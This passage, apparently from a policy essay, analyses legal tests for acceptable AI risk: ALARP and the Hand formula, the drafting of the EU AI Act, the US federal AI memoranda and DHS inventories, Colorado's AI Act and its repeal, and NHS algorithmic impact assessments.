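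ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", is stricter. In the leading English case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a miner had died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer could refuse a precaution only by showing that the sacrifice it required was grossly disproportionate to the risk. The court did not say how large the disproportion must be. If we assume a factor of 3, the company must spend up to €450,000 to prevent €150,000 of expected harm, so it has to install the valve.

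A duty to reduce risk "as far as possible", regardless of cost, would also require the valve, and the company would then have to deal with the remaining 1%. Suppose a duplicate control system costing €2 million would remove this risk entirely.

| Test | Valve: costs €200,000, prevents €150,000 | Duplicate system: costs €2 million, prevents €50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand formula | Not required | Not required |
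| ALARP, factor of 3 | Required (limit €450,000) | Not required (limit €150,000) |
| As far as possible, regardless of cost | Required | Required |

Proportionality concerns the whole system as well as each safeguard, so it does not fit into the table. A court would consider whether AI control is suitable for its aim, whether a less harmful method would work as well, and whether the harm is too great for what the city gains. If an ordinary controller saved as much water with a lower risk of flooding, the AI system would be unnecessary, however good its valve was.

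The Hand formula gives a euro the company saves the same weight as a euro a flooded household loses. An economist could defend this, since the company could skip the valve, pay for the damage and leave everyone €50,000 better off overall. The argument works only if the company actually pays and money can make up for the loss. It is much weaker if the flood could drown someone in a basement flat, and the residents never agreed to that risk. ALARP gives their safety extra weight without requiring the company to spend €2 million to prevent €50,000 of harm.

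### From "as far as possible" to "technically feasible"

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) argued that this was unworkable and that the law should require reasonableness instead.

Much of their evidence comes from medical devices. The international standard for managing device risks had treated "as far as possible" much like ALARP. The Commission objected in 2010, and a later version of the standard stated that manufacturers in Europe had to reduce all risks "without there being room for economic considerations". The bodies that certify devices complained that they no longer knew when manufacturers could stop reducing risk. At least one adviser told companies to keep their economic analysis in a separate document. This shows that a strict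 rule can encourage companies to hide their cost-benefit analysis, but not that the devices became less safe.

A safeguard can also make a system less useful. For example, the water company could nearly eliminate burst mains by keeping the pressure very low, but then nobody above the second floor would have water. EU law on medical devices requires manufacturers to reduce risks only where doing so does not worsen the balance of benefit and risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that the Commission copied much of the wording on medical devices into its AI proposal but left out this qualification.

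Reasonableness, on this view, depends on the likelihood and severity of the harm, the cost of precautions, and their effect on the system's usefulness. Small risks may need no further action. But a provider can fail the test even after doing everything possible to reduce the risk, if the remaining risk is too high for the benefits. A rule that only requires reducing risk "as far as possible" would allow such a system, unless someone also judged whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

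They preferred the European Parliament's draft and suggested ALARP as a compromise. ALARP suits AI, in their view, because some of its risks are very unlikely but very grave, and some regulators expect a greater disproportion for greater risks. The final Act took only part of this advice:

| | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far design must reduce risk | As far as possible | As far as technically feasible | As far as technically feasible |
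| Judgment on what remains | "Judged acceptable" | "Reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "Judged to be acceptable" |
| Weighing measures against the system's benefits | Not mentioned | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Experts and outside stakeholders | Not mentioned | Involved when relevant | Mentioned only in a recital |

A recital explains the purpose of an EU law but does not create duties by itself. The limit to risks that a provider may "reasonably" mitigate came from a third draft, written by the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments.

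So the final text does not specify whether cost matters. The duplicate control system is technically feasible, and on a strict reading the company would have to pay €2 million for it. Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought the rest of Parliament's wording would need to soften "technically feasible". Much of that wording is gone, but the Act still requires "appropriate and targeted" measures and an "appropriate balance" in carrying them out. These phrases would mean little if providers had to ignore cost, so a reading close to ALARP seems more plausible to me than the strict one.

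*Risk, reasonableness, and residual harm under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) also tries to reconcile caution with proportionality, using the Act's final text. It proposes adjusting requirements such as human oversight and cybersecurity to how severe and how uncertain a risk is. On this approach, the water company would need a better reason to leave out the valve if it had little data on how often the system fails. Teichmann stresses that measures must reflect the state of the art. The acceptable residual risk may therefore shrink over time, because a valve that costs €2 million today may cost €20,000 in five years.

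### When the harm has no price

The tests are harder to apply if the AI system decides who may enter a college. Anita Prinzie writes in *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems*, on a forum for standards experts, that there are many methods for defining an acceptable risk to health or safety but a lack of them for fundamental rights. If the system wrongly rejects a student, it may infringe the right to education, and its benefits to others typically cannot make up for that. Prinzie asked for suggestions, and the one reply recommended transparency and involving the people affected. These steps could help the provider reach a decision, but they do not define how much risk is acceptable.

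Courts sometimes have to put a price on the right, but it would be a mistake to use such sums in the Hand formula. They are compensation for a wrong, not a fee for which companies may commit it. In one case, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a man whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a system will unlawfully transfer the data of 10,000 people. At €400 each, the expected loss is €40,000, so under the formula a company could refuse a safeguard that cost €50,000.

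A provider can still compare costs and harms without putting a price on the harm. Suppose a second reader for borderline applications costs €200,000 and would prevent 50 wrongful rejections, which is €4,000 per student. A company that refuses to pay has to defend its refusal in those terms, even though the figure doesn't measure what the right to education is worth. It would be hard to call €4,000 grossly disproportionate to a lost place at college. If the second reader prevented only one wrongful rejection, the company would have a better case for refusing, though it should first look for a cheaper way to protect that student.

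Some harms should stay outside this comparison. If the software rejects qualified applicants because of their ethnicity, the provider has to fix or withdraw it, even if a fix would be expensive.

Rights can also conflict. To check whether the ranking is fair to disabled students, the company may have to collect data on disability, which intrudes on their privacy. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) proposes using proportionality to settle such conflicts in specific scenarios, with conclusions that assessors can revise when the facts change. The company might be justified in collecting the data for a one-off test by an outside auditor but not in keeping it in every applicant's file.

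### Putting severity first

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, think that the Act already contains a way to combine numbers with rights. The first step is to weigh the harm that a system may do to rights against the system's purpose. For example, the Act bans emotion recognition at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons. The second step is to weigh the reduction in risk from regulation against the burden on providers, deployers and regulators. Depending on the result, the law bans the system, imposes requirements or leaves it alone.

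This explains why the Act does not classify systems by risk alone, but it is less helpful to a provider that has to apply Article 9. Gasiola and colleagues write that the law is meant to apply the lightest treatment that brings the balanced risk down to an acceptable level. A provider would still need to know what that level is.

Their analysis of the word "combination" is more useful here. The simplest interpretation is expected value, in which an assessor multiplies the probability of each harm by its severity and adds up the results. In the alternative they call "severity-first", the assessor starts with a severity threshold and, at least at first, estimates probabilities only for harms above it.

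The choice can reverse the ranking of two risks. Suppose the water system could leave the city without water for a day, or let in contaminated water that kills people. The severity points are invented.

| Harm | Probability in a year | Severity | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day without water | 0.2 | 10 | 2 |
| Fatal contamination | 0.0005 | 1,000 | 0.5 |

The day without water is four times as important by expected value. If the company applies a severity threshold of 100, only the contamination passes it, so the company deals with the contamination first.

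The Act has features of the second approach. Gasiola and colleagues point to the ban on live facial recognition by police in public places, which has exceptions but does not depend on how probable the harm is. The list of high-risk uses also starts from areas where mistakes have grave effects. Probability matters later, when a provider argues that its listed system poses no significant risk. Legislators made these choices when they classified systems, but Article 9 does not oblige a provider to rank risks in the same way.

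There are still good reasons to put severity first. Severity is often easier to judge than probability. An assessor can know that contaminated water can kill without knowing how often a new controller will let it in. Putting severity first also makes an assessor less likely to overlook a small group facing a grave harm, such as the callers with speech disorders whose possible deaths scored below a database problem in the 2022 index.

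But this approach can neglect smaller, more frequent harms. If the company sold the system to 1,000 cities, it could expect 200 of them to lose water for a day each year, and a fatal contamination about once every two years. At that scale, it would be a mistake to ignore the outages. Someone could also imagine a fatal accident for almost any system, and a company that investigated all of them would have no money left to deal with the likely ones. I would use severity to decide what to investigate first, then count the smaller harms across everyone they affect before deciding what is acceptable.

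### Risk hacking

Gasiola and colleagues warn that providers and deployers who choose their own measurement method may choose the one that makes their system look safest. They call this "risk hacking", and it can be done without lying.

A provider can choose which event's probability to report. Suppose the college software has a 1 in 100,000 (0.001%) chance of making a serious error in any one decision. If colleges use it for 50,000 decisions a year, the chance of at least one serious error in the year is about 39%. As with the school district's error rates, the provider could report only the per-decision figure, which makes the risk sound negligible.

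A provider can also test too little. If it tries the software on 30 applications and sees no serious errors, it might report a probability of zero, just as it might after 300. A cautious statistician would instead use the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the results. With 95% confidence, that is about 10% after 30 clean tests and about 1% after 300. A provider that can report zero after 30 tests gains nothing from further testing and risks finding an error. Using the higher figure gives it a reason to continue, because more testing is the only way to bring that figure down.

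Some tests for acceptable risk are easier to manipulate than others. Suppose the water company's valve costs €200,000 and its true benefit is €250,000, so even the Hand formula requires it. The company could avoid that requirement by underestimating the benefit by a fifth. To avoid installing the valve under ALARP with a factor of 3, it would have to put the benefit below about €67,000, an underestimate of nearly three quarters, which an outside expert is much more likely to notice. This is another argument for gross disproportion, besides the residents' safety.

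Gasiola and colleagues recommend reporting probabilities under several interpretations, because no single one is right for every purpose. A college that saw both 0.001% and 39% would understand the risk better than if it saw only one. A provider could still choose a convenient scale for severity, which is harder to check because there are no test results to compare it with.

### When the provider is the judge

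The company that would have to pay for the valve also decides whether the city can do without it, and the residents whose homes may flood have no say. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept that this is a strong objection to reasonableness, because a commercial provider has an interest in resolving every doubt in favour of lower costs. They also admit that the phrase "as far as possible" at least signals that regulators will not tolerate recklessness.

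Their main reply is that the stricter wording would not remove the provider's discretion. Every provider stops reducing risk at some point, in practice at the "state of the art". The draft standard defines this as what is currently and generally accepted as good practice in technology, so companies' own habits help determine it. In 2023, Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to accept from AI, because it feared losing to OpenAI. If leading companies lower their precautions for commercial reasons, the accepted level of good practice may fall too.

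Standards could take the decision away from individual providers, but this one would leave much of it with them because it does not set the acceptable levels. It is also doubtful whether standards bodies should set those levels for rights. Fraser and Bello y Villarino describe these bodies as mostly made up of industry insiders with little experience of human rights, and note that civil society groups often lack the money and standing to take part. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into the Commission's role in September 2025. In the letter *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman thanks the Commission for clarifying how it oversees the process. That may make the process easier to follow, but it will not give a say to the people affected, such as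 a rejected student.

Regulators have more legitimacy. They can demand a provider's documents and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. But they will usually look at a system only after it is on the market, and Schuett expects actual fines to be much lower than the maximum. It would help more if the Commission published worked examples of acceptable and unacceptable risks before December 2027. Providers could then compare their own cases with these examples, and authorities could more easily show that a company had been too lenient.

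Documentation is the most practical of the replies. According to a recital, providers should "document and explain the choices made" about their measures. Article 9 requires them to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance. If the college software's maker decides beforehand to accept wrongly rejecting at most 1% of qualified applicants, and then measures 2%, it cannot quietly change the limit. But it could have set the limit at 5% from the start. An authority that reads the file can challenge that choice, but applicants and their advisers may never learn what the limit was, because the Act does not require the provider to publish the file, whereas Canadian departments have to publish their assessments.

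An injured person might also sue. Schuett leaves open whether Article 9 is meant to protect individuals or only the public in general, and in some EU countries a claim for damages may depend on the answer. If courts decide that it does protect individuals, a provider will have to consider that a judge may review its decision that a risk was acceptable when an injured person sues.

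## Risk acceptance and reasonable care in the United States

In US federal agencies, an official has to sign to accept the remaining risk, whereas the EU AI Act does not specify who at a company must judge it.

The requirement comes from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), a memorandum that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued on 3 April 2025. It directs agencies to adopt AI faster but sets minimum practices for "high-impact" uses. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects, for example, someone's rights, safety or access to public services. Agencies must presume that 15 kinds of use are high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and screening job applicants. The memo does not cover national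 security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices.

### What the official signs

An agency must complete an impact assessment before it deploys a high-impact system. The assessment has seven parts:

| Part | What the agency documents |
|---|---|
| Purpose and benefit | What the AI is for, and what the agency expects to gain compared with its existing process |
| Data and model | Whether the data and the model suit that purpose |
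| Impacts | Effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, the effects of not using AI, and planned mitigation |
| Reassessment | When the agency will repeat the assessment, and what it will do after a major change |
| Cost | Direct costs and any expected savings |
| Independent review | Concerns raised by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system |
| Risk acceptance | The signature of the official who accepts the risk |

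The US federal impact assessment covers benefits and alternatives better than the EU's fundamental rights impact assessment, which requires neither. A federal agency must compare the AI with the agency's current process. It must also give the reviewer's comments to the official who signs, so that the official cannot later claim not to have known about them.

But the memo gives the official no test for when to sign and when to refuse. It also calls for agencies to let officials accept risk at "the lowest appropriate level", and encourages them to choose people who are accountable for the programme's results. Such officials know the work well and will have to deal with any failure, but they may also have promised their superiors faster processing or more arrests, which gives them a reason to sign. Canada instead requires approval from more senior people as the impact level rises.

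The public may never learn who accepted the risk of a high-impact system. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists the questions that agencies answer in their yearly AI inventories, most of which they publish. For a deployed high-impact system, an agency reports whether it has completed an assessment and an independent review, and describes the potential impacts. None of the questions covers who accepted the risk or why, and M-25-21 does not require agencies to publish the assessment itself. The memo also creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by a system could not sue an agency for violating the memo.

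### Waivers and pilots

An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the minimum practices for a particular system. The officer must determine in writing, based on an assessment of that system's risks, that following the practice would either increase overall risks to safety or rights or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this decision. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, renew it every year and publish a summary with the reasons.

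The first ground makes sense if, for example, a hospital would have to switch off a working alarm while it finished the paperwork. The second is easier to abuse, because it does not mention the people affected, and an agency under pressure may regard any delay as unacceptable. Some agencies have a stricter rule. The National Archives, for example, will grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

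Few agencies have needed waivers. One of the few public examples is from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which uses AI to search documents for lessons from past work. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Department of Energy's inventory states that the chief AI officer waived the independent review and told OMB. The department also classifies the tool as not high-impact, in which case it would not have needed a waiver. A document search probably does little harm. For a more dangerous system, waiving independent review would matter more than waiving most other practices, because the official who accepts the risk would hear only from the team that built the system.

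Small trials do not need a waiver to be exempt from the minimum practices if the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency should still apply the practices "where practicable" and let people opt out where possible.

### What the 2024 memorandum required

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, a memorandum from the Biden administration, but kept much of it, including the impact assessment, the independent review and the waivers. In March 2025 a coalition led by the ACLU (2025), a civil liberties organisation, had asked the new administration to keep the inventories and minimum practices, and it largely did. Brookings also emphasises the continuity between the two memos.

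The largest changes concern affected people and acceptable risk. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) required agencies to consult affected communities about any system that could affect rights. In areas such as fraud detection, where consulting suspects is impractical, agencies could consult a representative group instead. M-25-21 requires only that agencies give users and the public a way to send feedback "where appropriate". Public hearings are now a recommendation. Its minimum practices also omit the duties to notify people of adverse decisions and to let them opt out.

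The 2024 memo also had a test for acceptable risk. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the risks, the agency should not use the AI. If the risks later exceeded an acceptable level and the agency could not reduce them enough, it had to stop using the AI. Under M-25-21, an agency must stop using the AI if it does not follow the minimum practices or if "proper risk mitigation" is impossible. M-25-21 does not mention weighing the benefits against the risks.

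Suppose an agency wants to use AI to look for fraud in food assistance. It expects to save $1 million a year and to wrongly suspend payments to 500 families, most of whom will get their money back within two months. The agency tests the system, trains its staff and offers appeals. Under the 2024 memo, the assessor would have to say whether the savings meaningfully outweigh the missed payments, and the agency would have to consult people who receive food assistance or their representatives. Under the 2025 memo, an official can read the same figures and accept the risk by signing.

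The older test was vague, and the agency would have applied it to its own project, so an official determined to use the system could have written that the benefits outweighed the risks. But anyone reviewing the file could have disputed that conclusion, which they can't do when the file contains only a signature accepting the risk.

The administration wanted to remove obstacles to AI adoption. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes chief AI officers' new role as "change agents and AI advocates" rather than overseers of "layers of bureaucracy". These officers also grant waivers and set up the independent reviews. They can still be careful, but their job now rewards adopting AI more than refusing it.

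The timing of assessments can also make it harder for an agency to refuse a system. The Federation of American Scientists found that agencies and vendors struggled to work out when in the purchasing process to assess risks. An agency that waits until just before deployment will meet the deadline, but it may already have paid for the system.

### After the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to follow the minimum practices or stop using the systems concerned. FedScoop contacted 28 of them that month. The Department of Veterans Affairs had answered all nine questions about risk management for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include help with reading colonoscopies and breast exams. The Department of Labor had also done so for its one high-impact use. NASA said its only high-impact system had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was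 incomplete. The Departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security had not published an update.

Some agencies complied by reclassifying their systems. The Department of Energy had listed two Microsoft Copilot tools at a laboratory as high-impact but later decided they were not, so the practices required for high-impact systems no longer applied. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. Both changes may well have been right, since office software and record-keeping rarely determine anyone's rights. But an agency can reclassify a riskier system in the same way. FedScoop reported that agencies' compliance plans differed in how many steps they took to classify a system.

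The Small Business Administration had found no high-impact uses. In September its inspector general called for better classification of such uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The same month, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found inconsistencies in how the tax service recorded its data-quality checks for high-impact models, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026). Inspectors general work inside the government but independently of the programmes they audit, so they can check inventory entries in ways that outsiders cannot.

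The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published its update in July, more than three months late. It had over 50 high-impact uses at various stages. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes several changes:

- Customs and Border Protection (CBP) decided that an identity app for travellers was not high-impact, gave no reason, and deleted its earlier answers about safeguards.
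- Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) reclassified a licence-plate tool as a pilot, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025.
- ICE retired "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated how likely immigrants awaiting a decision were to abscond.
- The Transportation Security Administration moved a screening tool up to high-impact.

The last change shows that reclassification can go in either direction. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, credited DHS with revising the list but objected that the department documents a system in less detail whenever it decides the system is less risky. He is right that it should do the opposite, because readers need more explanation when they are told that a system needs fewer safeguards.

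A complete inventory can still be uninformative. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in February that the January version of the DHS inventory contained the required information. It adds that the entries give little detail about how well the immigration tools perform. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that DHS and ICE have not met even the administration's minimal standards. Past inventories have also been incomplete. Lawfare reports that ICE was using about 42 AI tools in May 2024, while the public list showed 23.

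### When a human makes the decision

Agencies often argue that a system is not high-impact because a person reviews its output. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls this defence a fallacy. M-25-21 partly supports her view, since it allows a system to be classed as high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. But the AI must be a "principal basis" for that decision, and agencies can interpret those words narrowly.

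In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). This seems to conflict with M-25-21, which lists pre-employment screening among the presumed high-impact uses. ICE had also labelled a résumé-screening tool as high-impact before retiring it.

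The answer should depend on what the reviewer sees. If software ranks 1,000 applications and a recruiter reads all of them, the ranking may be a minor influence. If the recruiter reads only the top 50, the recruiter still chooses who is hired, but the software has in effect rejected the other 950.

### ICE's face-recognition app

Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counted 238 AI uses in the DHS inventory of January 2026, 86 of them for law enforcement. One was Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration agents use to confirm people's identities by photographing their faces and comparing them with government records. DHS lists the app as high-impact. The inventory does not include the app's assessment, but the entry shows unusually clearly how far the assessment had progressed.

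ICE began using the app on 20 May 2025, according to the copy of the inventory in DHS AI Explorer, an unofficial website. In January 2026, when agents were already using the app on people, the entry still listed both the testing and the impact assessment as "in-progress". FedScoop reported that ICE had not yet identified the app's potential impacts or finished its plans for detecting violations of privacy and civil liberties.

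Although M-25-21 requires an assessment before deployment, ICE could do this because the memo gave agencies a year to put the practices in place. The app went into use less than seven weeks after the memo was issued. Under M-24-10, whose deadline had passed in December 2024, ICE would have had to complete an assessment first unless it had a waiver or an extension.

CBP owns the face-matching models, which NEC supplies, and according to the entry, ICE did not train, test or evaluate them. ICE could reasonably rely on CBP for some of the evidence, but only if CBP tested the models in conditions similar to those in which agents use them on the street.

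Suppose, with invented figures, that a model wrongly matches a face to a record once in every 100 million comparisons. If it compares a traveller with 300 passengers on a flight, it will produce a false match in about three of every million searches. If an agent photographs someone and searches a database of 10 million other people, the chance of a false match is about one in ten. CBP could therefore report an excellent result at the airport that would be badly misleading for ICE, even though the model is the same.

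The purpose and the affected people differ too. A wrong match at an airport may delay a traveller for a few minutes with an officer, whereas a wrong match on the street could lead to detention and may also affect the person long afterwards. Biometric Update notes that results from such matching spread into other DHS vetting systems, which can affect whether a person may travel or enter the country, and that the inventory does not map these connections. An assessor who considered only the agent's encounter with the person would miss these later effects.

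DHS generally filled in the missing risk-management sections for its high-impact systems in July 2026, about 14 months after agents started using the app. Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, asked what had happened with these systems between April and July, when the memo required agencies to stop using any that did not comply. The inventory does not name the official who accepted the risk, who would be the obvious person to answer.

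### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, would have left courts to decide what risk was acceptable. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024. It covered companies and other organisations that developed or deployed "high-risk" AI, meaning systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions on matters such as jobs, housing, education and health care.

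The Act required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful treatment or impact that disadvantages people because of traits such as race, age or disability. Deployers also had to run a risk management programme, notify the people affected, and complete an impact assessment every year and after any substantial change to the system. The assessment would cover the system's purpose, benefits, data and performance, and whether it posed a risk of discrimination.

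Only the state's attorney general could enforce the Act. If a deployer had followed the rules, including the one on assessments, a court would presume that the deployer had used reasonable care, but the attorney general could rebut this presumption.

Suppose a Denver hospital uses AI to screen 1,000 job applicants, of whom 600 are under 40 and 400 are older. The software advances 180 of the younger applicants (30%) and 60 of the older ones (15%). The hospital records the gap in its assessment, finds that the software penalises long careers, has the vendor remove career length as an input, and tests the software again. If the attorney general sued over the remaining difference, the hospital would start with the presumption in its favour and a record of what it had done.

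If the hospital had recorded the gap and changed nothing, the attorney general could have used the file to prove that the hospital knew about it. A lawyer might therefore have advised a client to look less closely. The Act discouraged this by covering foreseeable risks as well as known ones, and by withholding the presumption from a deployer that had no assessment.

Reasonable care is a test of conduct, so the hospital could lose the case even if few people had been harmed, or win even if some older applicants had been wrongly rejected. Courts have tools for such judgments, including the Hand formula, but the Act did not specify how much a deployer had to spend to prevent one unfair rejection. Its main advantage over a signature from the official in charge of the project is that it gave the final decision to someone who would not save money by accepting the risk.

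### NIST and risk tolerance

A company had a second defence under the Act if it found and corrected a violation through testing, internal review or feedback, and also followed a recognised risk management framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency.

NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework organises risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. In the "map" function, an organisation describes the system's purpose and setting and the people it may affect. It then measures the risks and decides whether to go ahead.

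The NIST framework does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable. It defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives, and says the right level depends heavily on the setting. An organisation should follow any limits set by laws, regulations or professional rules, and where there are none, it should define and document a reasonable tolerance of its own. NIST also says that development and deployment should stop when the risk is unacceptable, for instance because severe harm is already occurring.

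Like the EU's draft standard, the framework has to serve many industries, so a single limit is impractical. A written risk tolerance also helps staff within an organisation show that a system has exceeded it.

NIST's definition concerns the organisation's readiness to bear risk, but other people often bear it. The Denver hospital might decide it can tolerate wrongly rejecting 5% of qualified applicants. It loses a few good nurses, whom it can replace from the remaining 95%, while each rejected applicant may lose a year's income. The hospital's tolerance would be reasonable from its own point of view, but it would be little evidence that the applicants should accept the risk. A legal duty of care would have required the hospital to consider the applicants as well.

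NIST's framework was also optional for federal agencies. In 2024, OMB encouraged them to use it for risks that the minimum practices did not cover, but the test for weighing benefits against risks came from OMB's memo.

### How Colorado's law ended

The Act was due to take effect in February 2026 but never did. Attempts to amend it failed in the regular legislative session of 2025 (EPIC, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026), and a special session that August only postponed it, to 30 June 2026 (Government Technology, *Colorado Passes Bill Amending Current AI Legislation*). The law also drew a federal legal challenge, according to Lowenstein Sandler.

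On 14 May 2026, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which repeals and replaces the Colorado AI Act. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). As of early December 2026, neither law is in force, but ordinary laws against discrimination still apply to decisions made with AI.

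The law replacing Colorado's AI Act drops the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Companies will instead have to disclose their use of automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions, keep records and respect certain consumer rights. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

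| | 2024 Act | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Make or are a substantial factor in important decisions | Materially influence important decisions |
| Impact assessment | Every year | None |
| Duty of reasonable care | Yes | No |
| Liability | Joint and several | According to each party's fault |
| Start | Never took effect | 1 January 2027 |

*Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, a comparison by Shook, Hardy & Bacon, describes the change in liability and adds that developers will be liable only for uses that they intended, marketed or agreed to in a contract. If a school used a tutoring score to place pupils in a behaviour programme, much as Racine's schools did with their dropout score, the developer would probably not be liable. This is fair to a developer who could not have known about the misuse, but it also removes a reason for developers to think about misuse they could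 easily have predicted. The EU AI Act requires providers to consider such misuse.

### The arguments over repeal

According to Byte Back (2026), critics of the 2024 Act objected to its breadth, its cost and the uncertainty over how to comply. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the technology industry feared companies would avoid doing business in Colorado. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the Act, and Ropes & Gray (2026) also point to scrutiny from the federal government. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the new text to a bipartisan committee set up in response to such concerns.

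The complaint about cost is strongest for small organisations. A landlord with 40 flats who buys a screening service cannot analyse the vendor's model, and a yearly assessment might cost more than the service. The complaint about uncertainty is weaker because, although "reasonable care" is vague, the presumption was meant to give companies a list of steps that would usually protect them. Colorado could have helped small deployers by letting them rely more on the developer's assessments, instead of dropping the duty for everyone.

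Civil rights and public-interest groups want earlier scrutiny. The ACLU's coalition argued that minimum practices make agencies analyse risks relative to benefits. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) goes further, urging state governments to ask first whether they should use AI at all, because too many leaders accept claims about its benefits and move straight to how to introduce it. The Colorado Act and M-25-21 both allow that question, but a deployer can complete the paperwork under either without seriously considering not using AI.

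Supporters of the new law can reply that it still covers a wide range of decisions, as Morrison Foerster (2026) also note, and that a person who knows an algorithm was involved is better placed to object. Knowing this will help when the error is visible in one person's file, such as a debt that belongs to somebody else, but it will help much less with discrimination. An older applicant to the Denver hospital would learn that software had influenced the rejection, but not that it had advanced 30% of younger applicants and 15% of older ones. The attorney general could ask for the hospital's records but might find no such comparison, because the hospital would no longer have to make one.

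## Assessments carried out with the people affected

US federal agencies no longer have to consult the people their AI systems affect, and a Canadian department can earn its consultation points by talking to federal colleagues. Two research organisations have tried to let affected people help decide what counts as a harm. Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies data and AI, designed an assessment for the National Health Service (NHS) that includes a workshop with patients. Data & Society, a research institute in New York, has tested its own workshops with a city, a charity and a company.

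### Access to NHS scans

The NHS AI Lab proposed a National Medical Imaging Platform, a collection of scans that researchers and companies could apply to use. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment user guide* (2022) describes the assessment that applicants would have to complete first, whether they wanted the scans for research or to train a medical product.

The institute's report describes a seven-stage process. Its main steps would work as follows for a company that wants chest X-rays to train a model that detects lung cancer. The company's staff first do a "reflexive exercise", in which they think through whom the model could help or harm. They might worry about missed tumours. At a workshop, patients may then raise other concerns, such as what it is like to wait six weeks for a second scan after a false alarm. A data access committee decides whether the company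 gets the X-rays. The company's assessment then becomes public, and the company keeps it up to date.

The design gives patients more influence than most consultations do, because the workshop comes before the decision on access and the company needs the X-rays. If the company treats the patients' concerns as a formality, it risks being refused access. But patients lose this influence if the company can get X-rays elsewhere, for example by buying them from a private hospital, because it can then skip the assessment altogether.

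It is also hard to say which patients should attend. Some have scans in the database, while others will have scans that the finished product analyses, perhaps in another country. The first group may care most about privacy and the second about accuracy. The company has no product to show either group yet, so patients can comment on its plans but cannot find faults by trying the product.

### Whether the NHS used the design

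It was uncertain from the beginning whether the platform would be set up. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *MoU for algorithmic impact assessment project* (2021), its agreement with the health service, promised steps to follow if the NHS AI Lab set it up. The institute's report still called the platform "proposed" in February 2022.

According to slides published by UKAuthority, a trial of the assessment was to run from spring 2022 as part of the process for granting access to national imaging collections. An undated page from the NHS Transformation Directorate describes the trial as under way and gives the National Covid-19 Chest Imaging Database as an example of these collections. The NHS may therefore have tried the assessment on existing scans without waiting for the platform.

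It is unclear from these statements whether a patient workshop ever took place, whether any applicant finished an assessment or whether the platform opened. The NHS design is a useful model of how patients could take part, but it provides no evidence of what happens when they do. The pilots run by Data & Society are more informative about that.

### A chatbot for survivors of violence

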